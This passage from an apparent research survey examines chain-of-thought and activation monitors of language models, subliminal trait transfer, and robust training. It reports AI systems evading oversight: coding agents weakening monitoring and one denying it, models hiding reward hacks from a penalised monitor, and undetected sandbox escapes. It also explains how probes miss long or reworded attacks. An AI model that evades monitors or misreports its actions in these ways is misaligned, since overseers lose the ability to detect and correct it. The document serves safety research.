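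## Monitors and signals that are invisible in text

Reward models for text mostly fail on things a reader can see, such as length and flattery. Text can also carry a signal that a model picks up and a careful reader misses, which matters for monitors that read a language model's output. The clearest example seems to need two models with a common origin. Much of the recent trouble with monitors arises more simply, because the monitored model doesn't write down the information the monitor needs. All of this evidence concerns language models.

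### What "imperceptible" can mean for text

A pixel value can change by one step out of 255 without anyone noticing. Text has no equivalent small change, because a writer either replaces a token or leaves it alone, and readers can see every character. Researchers also have no agreed measure of distance between texts that they could cap, as they cap changes to pixels. Counting changed letters doesn't work, because "The patient can go home" and "The patient cannot go home" differ by three letters and mean opposite things, while a paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep the meaning. Measuring distance in meaning usually takes another language model, which may itself miss some differences.

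Under a working definition that needs no measure of distance, a signal in text is imperceptible if it is a regularity that affects a model but that a competent reader cannot identify. "Reader" here means a person reading the text, not a statistician comparing whole datasets. Such a person sees every character but may miss how often each one occurs. Suppose a model writes the digit 7 in 11% of positions instead of 10%. In one sequence of 30 digits, chance typically moves the share by about 5.5 percentage points, so no reader would notice one extra point. Over 10,000 such sequences, chance moves it by only about 0.05 points, so a simple count would reveal the excess.

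The definition covers only whether a signal can be perceived. An imperceptible signal need not be fragile, since a surplus of 7s could survive a lot of editing. Showing that such a signal is a non-robust feature therefore requires a separate test. The definition also excludes anything the model did not write.

### Traits carried by lists of numbers

The best-known candidate is subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025. A "student" model trained on data from a "teacher" model picks up one of the teacher's traits, even though the data seem unrelated to it.

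Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* and repeat it on models with public parameters. They instruct the teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers and separators. The student, which never sees the instruction about cats, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The researchers then ask the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is, 100 times each, and count the answers that contain "cat".

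Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, and in up to 50.4% after training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With different background instructions, the rate after training reached 97.9%.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models. They also proved a result that helps explain why a shared starting point matters. Let θ₀ be the student's starting parameters and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's, where Δ is a small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let J describe how the outputs on the training inputs respond to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

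η JᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step

The dot product of this movement with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. The student's first step therefore never points away from the change that produced the trait, whatever the training inputs are about. If the student starts from different parameters than the teacher did, its outputs also differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to the trait, and the guarantee no longer holds.

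The theorem's guarantee is limited, because the dot product can be close to zero and real training takes many steps. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to the animal experiments, where the teacher gets its trait from an instruction and its parameters don't change.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how the student trains. Many developers adapt a model with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. The addition's size depends on its rank. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. With the student's usual background instructions, mentions of wolves rose from 1.0% at rank 2 to 50.4% at rank 32, then fell to 10.3% at rank 512. The effect peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and it didn't appear for dolphins at any rank. It disappeared when the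 team trained all the parameters.

Context mattered as much. At rank 32, the 50.4% fell to 12.9% when the researchers left out the background instructions from the student's training. Those instructions contained the name "Qwen". Most of the effect remained when the researchers applied the LoRA addition only at that word, and most of it disappeared when they switched the addition off only there.

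Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact of LoRA and an unstable way to transmit behaviour. Their conclusion is well supported for the models they tested, but it may not hold in other settings. Cloud and colleagues got their strongest and most consistent results through OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models. Nief and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Morgulis and Hewitt, who transferred such effects more reliably with a trained steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations.

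### How this compares with the relabelled photographs

Subliminal learning resembles the experiments in which Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on mislabeled photographs. In both cases, a second network learns from information that a first network left in the training set, and a person inspecting the data would not predict the outcome.

But the two kinds of network learn different things. The networks trained on relabelled photographs learned something true about the world, since they could then recognise real frogs, and the information passed between networks of different designs. In subliminal learning, the student trains on lists of numbers that contain no facts about wolves. It learns which numbers a model like itself writes when told to love wolves, which doesn't help a model with a different origin. Subliminal learning is therefore closer to the perturbations that Nakkiran tied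 to a single network, or to Wallace's distillation through a network's mistakes.

The numbers seem to meet the working definition of an imperceptible signal, but they don't meet the definition of a non-robust feature, which requires a pattern to predict the correct label on ordinary data and to fail under a small perturbation. There is no correct label here, and the sensitivity to background instructions concerns where the student shows the trait, not whether a slight change to the numbers would reverse it.

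Two explanations from 2025, both described by Nief and colleagues, make the signal look less alien. Zur and colleagues propose that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the score of "owl" also raises the score of unrelated numbers such as "087". They attribute this to a language model scoring a huge vocabulary from far fewer activations, which is the overlap between familiar features that the superposition account describes. Schrodi and colleagues found that the trait is transmitted through the few positions where a teacher with the trait and one without it would write different tokens, and that the effect vanished when they excluded those positions from training. Someone who can run both teachers can therefore locate a signal that no one would find by reading the numbers.

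### Who or what is pushing on the monitor

The UK AI Security Institute's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one advanced model reviews another's actions and the text in which it plans them, often called a chain of thought. Pressure on such a monitor can come from an outside attacker, from training, or from the monitored model itself.

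An outside attacker fits the usual adversarial-example setting. The monitor is a fixed classifier, and the attacker searches for a way to change a harmful input so that the monitor misjudges it but it remains just as harmful. Attackers find such inputs for current monitors.

When developers reward a model for passing the monitor, they change the model itself, not just one input. The model may stop misbehaving, or it may keep misbehaving but write about it less. The second outcome can occur without anyone intending it because, as with a reward model, training favours any behaviour that the score fails to penalise.

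A capable model can also weaken monitoring on its own, without a search or any reward for passing the monitor. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (October 2026) covered two OpenAI agents that weakened monitoring during ordinary engineering work. One of them then denied it. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the agents failed to understand why monitoring matters or tend to avoid being monitored. In either case, this would not be an adversarial example, because the agents did not fool a classifier with a misleading input.

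### Training that reaches the written reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for that model, provides the clearest measurements of training pressure. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn credit without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with such hacks became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

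The first figure would be misleading on its own, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If the 26% rise applied to the shortcuts themselves, there would be 126 at the end, 46 silent and 80 mentioned. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen by only a tenth. The much larger drop in vocabulary suggests that the model also used fewer telltale words when it did mention a shortcut. A monitor that counted those words would have shown a big improvement even though the behaviour got worse.

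In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, although we can't tell from two small runs how large the effect would be elsewhere. Similarly, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had earlier reported that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and led the model to hide its intent.

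Developers can avoid a direct penalty more easily than indirect pressure. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that a model uses many of the same parameters to write its reasoning and its answers, so training that makes the answers look good may also alter the reasoning. Pressure can also build up across training runs if developers repeatedly use a monitor to find and close loopholes. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google's policy of not training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. Google does use them to repair its training environments, which is the kind of pressure that can build up across runs.

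### How much the written reasoning still reveals

If a model needs to write a plan down to carry it out, it can't hide the plan by leaving it out of its reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) builds on this idea. The reasoning doesn't have to be a faithful record of everything the model computes, as long as the model can't do anything dangerous without writing down enough for a monitor to notice.

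That condition is getting harder to meet. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without written working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best earlier model solved problems that would take about 6 minutes.

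Models may get better at reasoning without writing out the steps as their general capability grows. If so, not penalizing the written reasoning could help keep it honest, but models would still need less of it.

Models are also gaining control over what they do write. One benchmark tests this with more than 13,000 tasks in which a model must solve a problem while following a rule about how its reasoning should look. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports scores between 0.1% and about 15.4% for 13 models tested by an OpenAI-led team. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-6 Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time in reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Two earlier models did so far less often, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. The increase has not been steady. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more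 control than any model current in October 2026, though nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark did not yet exist.

These scores measure what models can do when someone asks them to. The UK institute likewise tested models under explicit instructions to omit certain content, and has no figures for how often they do so in normal use. Recent models were better at omitting the content than earlier ones, but still struggled to do so consistently over tens of thousands of words.

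The institute also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor saw only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused, which made up 64% of all its test runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so neither the 45% nor the 16% is an estimate for ordinary use. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

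Knowing about the monitor can also change behaviour. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told they were being monitored. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

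### Missing information is a different problem

Most of these results are failures of disclosure. When a model takes a shortcut and doesn't mention it, a monitor may understand the text correctly and still find no sign of the shortcut.

One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine replacing the monitor with a careful expert who reads the same text.

- If the expert would notice the problem, the monitor made a mistake, and a non-robust feature is one possible cause.
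- If another model could recover the hidden content from the text but the expert could not, the text carries an imperceptible signal.
- If the text doesn't contain the information at all, no reader could have recovered it, and training the monitor to resist perturbations would not help.

Unwritten maths working and unmentioned shortcuts belong in the last group. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes a similar distinction between legibility, meaning whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning that the answer required. When coverage is low, some of the reasoning is missing from the text, so the monitor cannot misread it. Poor legibility is closer to the worry about imperceptible patterns, particularly if a model reasons in a code that only models can follow. But poor legibility would still have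 to be distinguished from fragility, since such a code can be stable.

The sandbox results are more ambiguous. The actions were visible to the monitor, and an expert might have recognised some of the escapes it missed. Researchers would have to show that slight, harmless-looking changes to the same actions switched the monitor's verdict before attributing the misses to non-robust features. The published figures don't show whether this happens.

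The difference affects what developers should try to fix. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a sequence of five conditions, each with its own way of failing, and recommends looking for the first one that fails. The monitor's ability to catch harm is one of the five, so a more robust monitor can't make up for reasoning that the model never wrote down.

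### Probes as working monitors

Activation probes are an obvious response, because reasoning that a model doesn't write down must still pass through its activations. OpenAI is looking into monitoring activations for this reason. Probes are also among the safeguards that thezvi lists as running while people use Gemini 4 Argon, though Google gives few details about them.

The most detailed public figures are from Kramár and colleagues, who used probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect users seeking help with a cyberattack. The table shows how often several of their monitors failed. The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A language model produced the reworded attacks by hiding each request inside a story. In the last row, the monitor is Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, given the prompt and instructions about what to flag.

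| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Reworded attacks missed | False alarms on long, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, short training prompts | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, long prompts added | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
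| Probe the team selected | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose each of 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 5, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 2, and the probe flags the prompt. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe can miss the request even if it scores every token correctly.

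The selected probe instead looks for the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens. This risks false alarms, because a long prompt contains hundreds of thousands of such stretches and any of them might score high by chance. One probe that relied on maximum scores caught all the long attacks but also flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. Adding long prompts to the training data also worked, but at 22 times the training cost.

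A single summary score can hide these differences. The selected probe's overall error was 2.64%, even though it missed more than a quarter of multi-turn attacks and two-fifths of reworded ones. The team weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because almost all users are harmless and blocking them is a serious problem. This weighting is sensible for a product with many users, but an overseer watching for one rare, catastrophic action would want misses to count for more, and the same probe would then score much worse.

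Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to a language model. This combination had a lower error than either monitor alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

Probes can be much more robust on other tasks. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tests probes that detect whether an agent has read a planted instruction, for example in a web search result. Probes trained in English transferred well to Chinese, and vice versa. When a language model repeatedly rewrote the planted text until the agent was compromised, the probes still scored 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the rewrites were selected for fooling the agent, and the probes could do worse on text selected to fool them.

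These probes and Google's both look for something in the input, so researchers can check the right answer for every training example. Researchers have no comparable source of labels for reasoning that a model does not write down. They can instruct a model to conceal a plan and train a probe on the result, but a model that conceals a plan without being told to may represent it differently, and researchers can't tell from the text which examples the probe got wrong.

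## Whether robust training is necessary or sufficient

According to premise 5, only training that removes non-robust features can repair oversight that depends on human concepts. This combines the claim that such training is necessary with the claim that it is sufficient, and either could be false while the other is true. Even if both were false, developers would still care about a weaker third claim.

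- Robust training is **necessary** if an overseer can't trust the concepts read from a model without it.
- Robust training is **sufficient** if the concepts an overseer reads from a robust model are always human ones.
- Robust training **helps** if it makes a model easier to understand, or its concepts more human, than they would otherwise be.

One robust model with clearly non-human concepts would show that robust training is not sufficient. It is harder to show that robust training is not necessary, because researchers have no agreed test of when to trust an interpretation of a model. To show that robust training helps, they need to compare models that differ in little besides that training. The best comparison of this kind uses a small language model, while most of the evidence about sufficiency comes from image classifiers.

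### A matched comparison in GPT-2

Robust image classifiers produce clearer feature visualizations than ordinary ones, but a clear picture of a unit doesn't show that the computation around it is simple. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested both properties in GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 124 million parameters. Elimadi trained seven copies further on the same billion tokens in the same order. One copy had ordinary training, and the other six minimised

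L = (1 − α) · L_clean + α · L_adv

L_clean is the usual next-token prediction loss. L_adv is the same loss after an attack on the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input. The attack could move each embedding by 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. It raised the loss of the ordinary copy by 1.64 and that of the most robust copy by 0.36.

The main task was to identify who receives something. After "Anna and Tom left the café, and Tom handed the keys to", the model should prefer "Anna". Both copies preferred the right name on more than 99% of prompts, so any difference in their structure can't be due to one copy being better at the task.

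Elimadi trained SAEs of the same size on both copies. The reconstruction error was only 2.65% lower for the robust copy, though the difference was consistent across three training runs. The robust copy had 26% fewer SAE features active at the relevant words (1,196, compared with 1,612 in the ordinary copy). It took 276 features to account for 90% of the features' estimated influence on the answer in the robust copy, and 343 in the ordinary one.

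The other test concerned circuits, which are parts of a network that can perform a task largely on their own. Elimadi treated GPT-2 as a graph with 32,491 connections, or edges, ranked the edges by their estimated importance, and kept only the top ones. Every other edge carried the values it would have had if the two names in the prompt had been swapped. The faithfulness of a circuit is then

F = (Y_circuit − Y_swapped) / (Y_original − Y_swapped)

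where Y is the margin by which the model prefers the correct name. Suppose the margin is 4 on the original prompt and −4 on the swapped one. A circuit that produces a margin of 3.2 has a faithfulness of 7.2/8, or 90%. The table shows the smallest circuit tested that reached each level.

| Faithfulness | Edges, ordinary copy | Edges, robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
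| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust copy had no advantage at 85% or below, but a large one above that. The high levels matter most to an overseer, because a cause the overseer hasn't noticed could lie in whatever the circuit leaves out. Three other robust copies that passed a check for false robustness also needed far fewer edges than the ordinary copy at 90% and 95%. A robust model trained on a second collection of text also needed far fewer at both levels, with 2,000 edges rather than 8,000 at 95%.

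The edge counts make the difference look larger than it is. With 1,000 edges, faithfulness was 87% in the ordinary copy and 91% in the robust one. The ordinary copy then gained only four points between 1,000 and 8,000 edges, so a small gap in faithfulness became a large gap in the number of edges needed. The robust copy also didn't stay above 95%, as its faithfulness was 97% with 2,000 edges, 92% with 4,000 and 98% with 8,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as it grew, the robust copy would need 8,000 edges and the ordinary copy 16,000.

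However, robust training hurt performance on a second task, called Greater-Than, in which the model reads that something began in a certain year and should give more probability to later end years than to earlier ones. The difference between those probabilities was 0.67 in the ordinary copy and 0.44 in the robust one, and it fell steadily as the copies became more robust. The robust copy again used fewer SAE features, but perhaps only because it had partly lost its ability to do the task.

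This is good evidence that robust training can help, but it comes from one small model, one kind of attack and one narrow task on which the copies performed equally well. Elimadi didn't test whether people could understand the smaller circuits. A thousand edges are still a lot to read, and the method doesn't require any of them to match a human concept.

### Images that divide robust classifiers

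If robust training were sufficient, a robust classifier should sort images into categories much as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for images where this fails. They took four ImageNet classifiers trained to withstand changes of up to 4 steps out of 255 in each pixel value. For each pair of classifiers, a search algorithm adjusted the inputs to an image generator until, for example, one classifier labeled the image a lion and the other labeled it a race car, both with high confidence. The generator kept the images looking like objects, whereas a direct search over pixels might have produced noise.

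The team made 1,008 such images and recruited 60 people to choose between the two categories. Ten people judged each image. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, where chance is 50%, on images made so that it and another classifier would disagree. The other participants' majority choice predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

The design partly explains the near-chance scores. The two classifiers give opposite answers on every image, so whichever category a person picks, exactly one classifier agrees. The average over the four classifiers must therefore be 50%. Classifiers that matched people on almost every ordinary photograph would also average 50% on these images.

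Under this design, one classifier could have scored much higher than the others. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The real scores therefore show that none of the four had human-like categories that the other three lacked, but they don't measure how far the four as a group are from people.

Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues had not used to make the images. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while pairs of people agreed 81.3% of the time. Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the classifiers got a little over halfway from chance to the human level. Even the best classifier agreed with people less often than the majority view of other participants did.

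These images came from a search for disagreements between robust classifiers, so they may be unusually hard for other robust classifiers too, and the 14-point gap is not an estimate for ordinary photographs. The comparison also does not show whether robust training brought the classifiers closer to people, because it included no ordinary classifiers. The result still counts strongly against sufficiency, because sufficiency is a claim about all the concepts read from a robust model, and people had fairly consistent views about these images.

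### Model metamers

Classification tests compare only final answers. The earlier *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) compared what people treat as the same with what networks treat as the same at each layer. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. A model metamer is an image or sound that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a natural image or sound does.

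The team made each model metamer by starting from noise and adjusting it until the network's activations at a chosen layer matched those produced by, for example, a photograph of a dog. Later layers matched too, and the network classified the result as a dog. If the network was insensitive only to differences that people also ignore, people should have seen a dog as well. Participants sorted the images into 16 categories. For speech-recognition networks, participants listened to sounds and picked the word they heard from a list of 793.

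People's accuracy fell almost to chance on metamers from the last layers of ordinary vision networks, many of which looked like noise. Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognise, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. This agrees with what Engstrom and colleagues found when they matched activations and judged the pictures by eye. But metamers from late layers remained less recognisable than natural images in every network tested.

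More robust networks did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but most of it came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Reznik and colleagues likewise found no significant link between robustness and agreement with people, though their sample of 17 classifiers was too small to rule out a moderate one.

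Feather and colleagues also compared two modified networks that seemed equally robust but had very different metamers. That comparison now looks less reliable. One of the two designs imitates the first stage of visual processing in the brain, and Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, suspect that earlier tests overstated its robustness. They had to leave out all models of this design because a standard set of attacks would not run on them properly.

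A defender of sufficiency could reply that today's robust networks are simply not robust enough. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give this reply some support. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it saw a given class. They then measured how many dimensions the resulting images spanned, using

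d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance of the images along one independent direction. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, d is 10. Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class had a d of about 10. For an ordinary network's images, d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. In other words, a network can see a cat after slight adjustments to almost any noise.

Across 18 networks, the set of images a network accepted as a given class had fewer dimensions when the network was more robust. Even in the most robust networks, these sets had far more dimensions than real photographs do, and their images began to look right to people only in the few classes with the fewest dimensions. The measured gap is probably too large, because the comparison used real photographs, while people also recognize a cat in drawings and grainy pictures. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that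 full robustness may be impossible until networks and people accept similar sets of images. If so, a perfectly robust classifier might have categories fairly close to human ones, but existing robust training doesn't produce such a classifier.

### What a cap on perturbations assumes

Part of the explanation is the cap developers put on perturbation size. Training treats every image within the cap as equivalent to the original photograph, but people don't judge similarity that way.

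Many changes that people ignore exceed the cap. A photograph shifted one pixel to the left looks the same, but its pixel values can change by 255 steps where black meets white, and the cap is usually 4 or 8. Turning the picture slightly or dimming the light can also exceed the cap without changing what people see in it.

The cap can also permit changes that matter. Suppose a faint shadow on an X-ray is a real sign of disease and differs from its surroundings by 3 steps. With a cap of 4, the attacker can erase the shadow while the label remains "disease". The network then learns not to rely on a sign that a radiologist would use. Robust training lowers accuracy on medical images, and some of that loss could come from cases like this, though no one has measured how much.

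Most possible images lie outside the small neighbourhoods that the cap allows around training images. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a cap of 8 steps lets a CIFAR-10 image move a distance of at most 1.74, while two random points in the same space are typically about 22.6 apart. Reznik and colleagues point out that robust training does not directly specify where categories should end outside these neighbourhoods, where their images lay.

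Feather and colleagues trained speech networks against attacks that altered either the sound wave or a cochleagram, a representation of sound modelled on the inner ear. Metamers from the networks trained on cochleagram attacks were easier for people to recognise. How closely robust training matches a network to human perception thus seems to depend heavily on which changes the developers decide to treat as irrelevant.

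### Training on human-like visual experience

Developers can also bring human assumptions into training without attacks. Newborns see blurry images with little contrast or colour, and their vision improves over many years. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated this development when training networks. They degraded the training images, then gradually restored sharpness, contrast and colour on a schedule based on measurements of human vision from birth to age 25.

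The test pictures combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of decisions that match the shape, out of all decisions that match either the shape or the texture. Adults score about 0.96. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million photographs.

| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
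|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.34 | 63.0% |
| Developmental, tuned for accuracy | 0.70 | 65.0% |
| Developmental, balanced | 0.83 | about 58.7% |

A version tuned for shape reached a shape bias of 0.90. Of the changes tested alone, the development of contrast had the largest effect, giving a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for blur.

The balanced version also withstood attacks better, although it wasn't trained on any. Under the strongest setting of a common attack, accuracy rose from 11% to 39%. Adversarial training took 4.62 times as long and worked well against attacks similar to those used in training, but the developmental networks did better on some kinds of noise and on most ordinary image degradations.

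These results count against the narrow claim that only adversarial training can make networks rely on more human-like cues. They fit the broader view of Ilyas and colleagues that developers have to build human priors into training somehow. They don't show that an overseer could trust the concepts read from such a network. Lu and colleagues measured which cues drove decisions and where in the picture they were, but not whether people could correctly interpret individual units. Their attacks were also narrower than the set Hoak and colleagues used, so a stronger search might lower the 39% figure.

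Likeness to humans in one respect also doesn't guarantee robustness or likeness in another. Hoak and colleagues compared 118 vision models on 106 benchmarks of similarity to brain recordings, human behaviour and performance on visual tasks. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness. Average similarity to human behaviour explained at most 7.1%, and that link was statistically significant only for the weakest attack. The six benchmarks that correlated most strongly with robustness all concerned how models respond to texture, some of them by setting it against shape. With so many benchmarks, a few would correlate with robustness by chance, but the shared focus on texture makes chance a less likely explanation. It also agrees with the results of Lu and colleagues. The attacks changed pixel values by at most 1 step out of 255, so the pattern may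 differ for stronger attacks.

### Borrowing a robust model's features

Another option is to keep the ordinary model and use a robust one to describe it. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) did this for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*. They ran the same photographs through a robust ResNet-50 and recorded its features, which are easier to visualise. They then used a decision tree, which splits the photographs by yes-or-no rules, to find features whose presence or absence was associated with the ordinary model's mistakes.

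For example, the ordinary model misclassified 30.9% of photographs of purses. One of the robust model's features seemed to respond to buckles. When that feature was weak, the ordinary model's error rate was 41.8%, and these photographs accounted for 64% of its errors on purses. An engineer could then collect more pictures of purses without buckles.

The description is useful for identifying when the ordinary model tends to fail, but it doesn't explain why and may not be faithful to that model. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that the features are attributes of the data and not necessarily part of the model under inspection. The ordinary model might never detect buckles. Purses without them might also tend to be made of soft fabric or to appear in cluttered scenes, and either could cause the errors.

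The method is also weak where premise 1 predicts trouble, because if a non-robust feature causes an error, a robust model's features will probably not include it. The results are consistent with this. Singla and colleagues looked for rules that picked out a group containing at least a fifth of a class's errors, with an error rate at least ten percentage points above the class average. With one split per tree, they found such a rule for 97.7% of classes when explaining the robust model's own errors, but for only 59.6% when explaining the ordinary model's. Some of the gap may arise because robust models usually make more errors, which leaves more room to find a group with a much higher error rate.

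People generally found the borrowed features easy to describe. In a study with 14 machine-learning practitioners, all could describe them in at least one of the two cases they examined. But the practitioners were analysing the robust model's errors, so the study doesn't show whether borrowed features help people understand an ordinary model.

### Causal tests without human labels

Researchers could edit the buckles out of photographs and check whether the ordinary model makes more mistakes. If it did, they would have evidence that buckles matter to that model, which the borrowed description does not provide. This test does not require training a robust model.

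Some causal tests don't need a named concept either. Elimadi's faithfulness measure worked on both the ordinary and robust copies of GPT-2. It compares the output of a partial circuit with that of the whole model, so it can show how much a proposed explanation leaves out even if no one can say what the missing part represents. If a readable circuit were 85% faithful, an overseer would know to treat the remaining 15% as unexplained.

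One drawback is that the ordinary copy needed about half of all its edges to pass 95% on one simple task. Another is that the score covered only 200 prompts and the difference between two names. The test would not detect a rare word that changed the model's behaviour but appeared in none of those prompts. Anything that had the same effect on the original and swapped prompts would also cancel out in the comparison.

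Causal tests therefore weaken the claim that robust training is necessary, but partly by setting a lower standard. Like other partial explanations, they can't rule out a dangerous concept somewhere in a model. Robust training can't rule that out either, because robust classifiers still differ so much from people.

### Adversarial training of language models in 2026

Developers already use adversarial training on leading language models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Red* how OpenAI used an automated attacker to train GPT-5.6, the company's most robust model at the time against planted instructions. They still consider robustness far from solved. Such work aims to make models behave well under attack, not to make their concepts easier to interpret.

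Searching for attacks in text is slow because a program has to try different combinations of tokens. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the computation required often makes this impractical during training. Many researchers instead perturb the token embeddings, where they can calculate the most damaging direction. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) studied why training on perturbed embeddings also protects against attacks in text. They proved an upper limit on the error under attack for a simplified linear model, and showed that this limit falls as the perturbations used in training grow.

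They also measured the trade-off on six real models. In the table, attack success is how often one standard automated attack made the model comply with a harmful request. The win rate is how often a language-model judge rated the model's answers above those of an older reference model, corrected for length.

| Model | Attack success, before → after | Win rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
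| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

The main drawback was reduced usefulness, since training took less than 17 minutes per model. An improved method from Fu and Wang raised Vicuna's win rate to 65.1% and Mistral's to 29.1%, with slightly weaker protection against this attack. It lowered Llama-3.1's win rate to 29.7%. These are small models, and large developers may manage the trade-off better.

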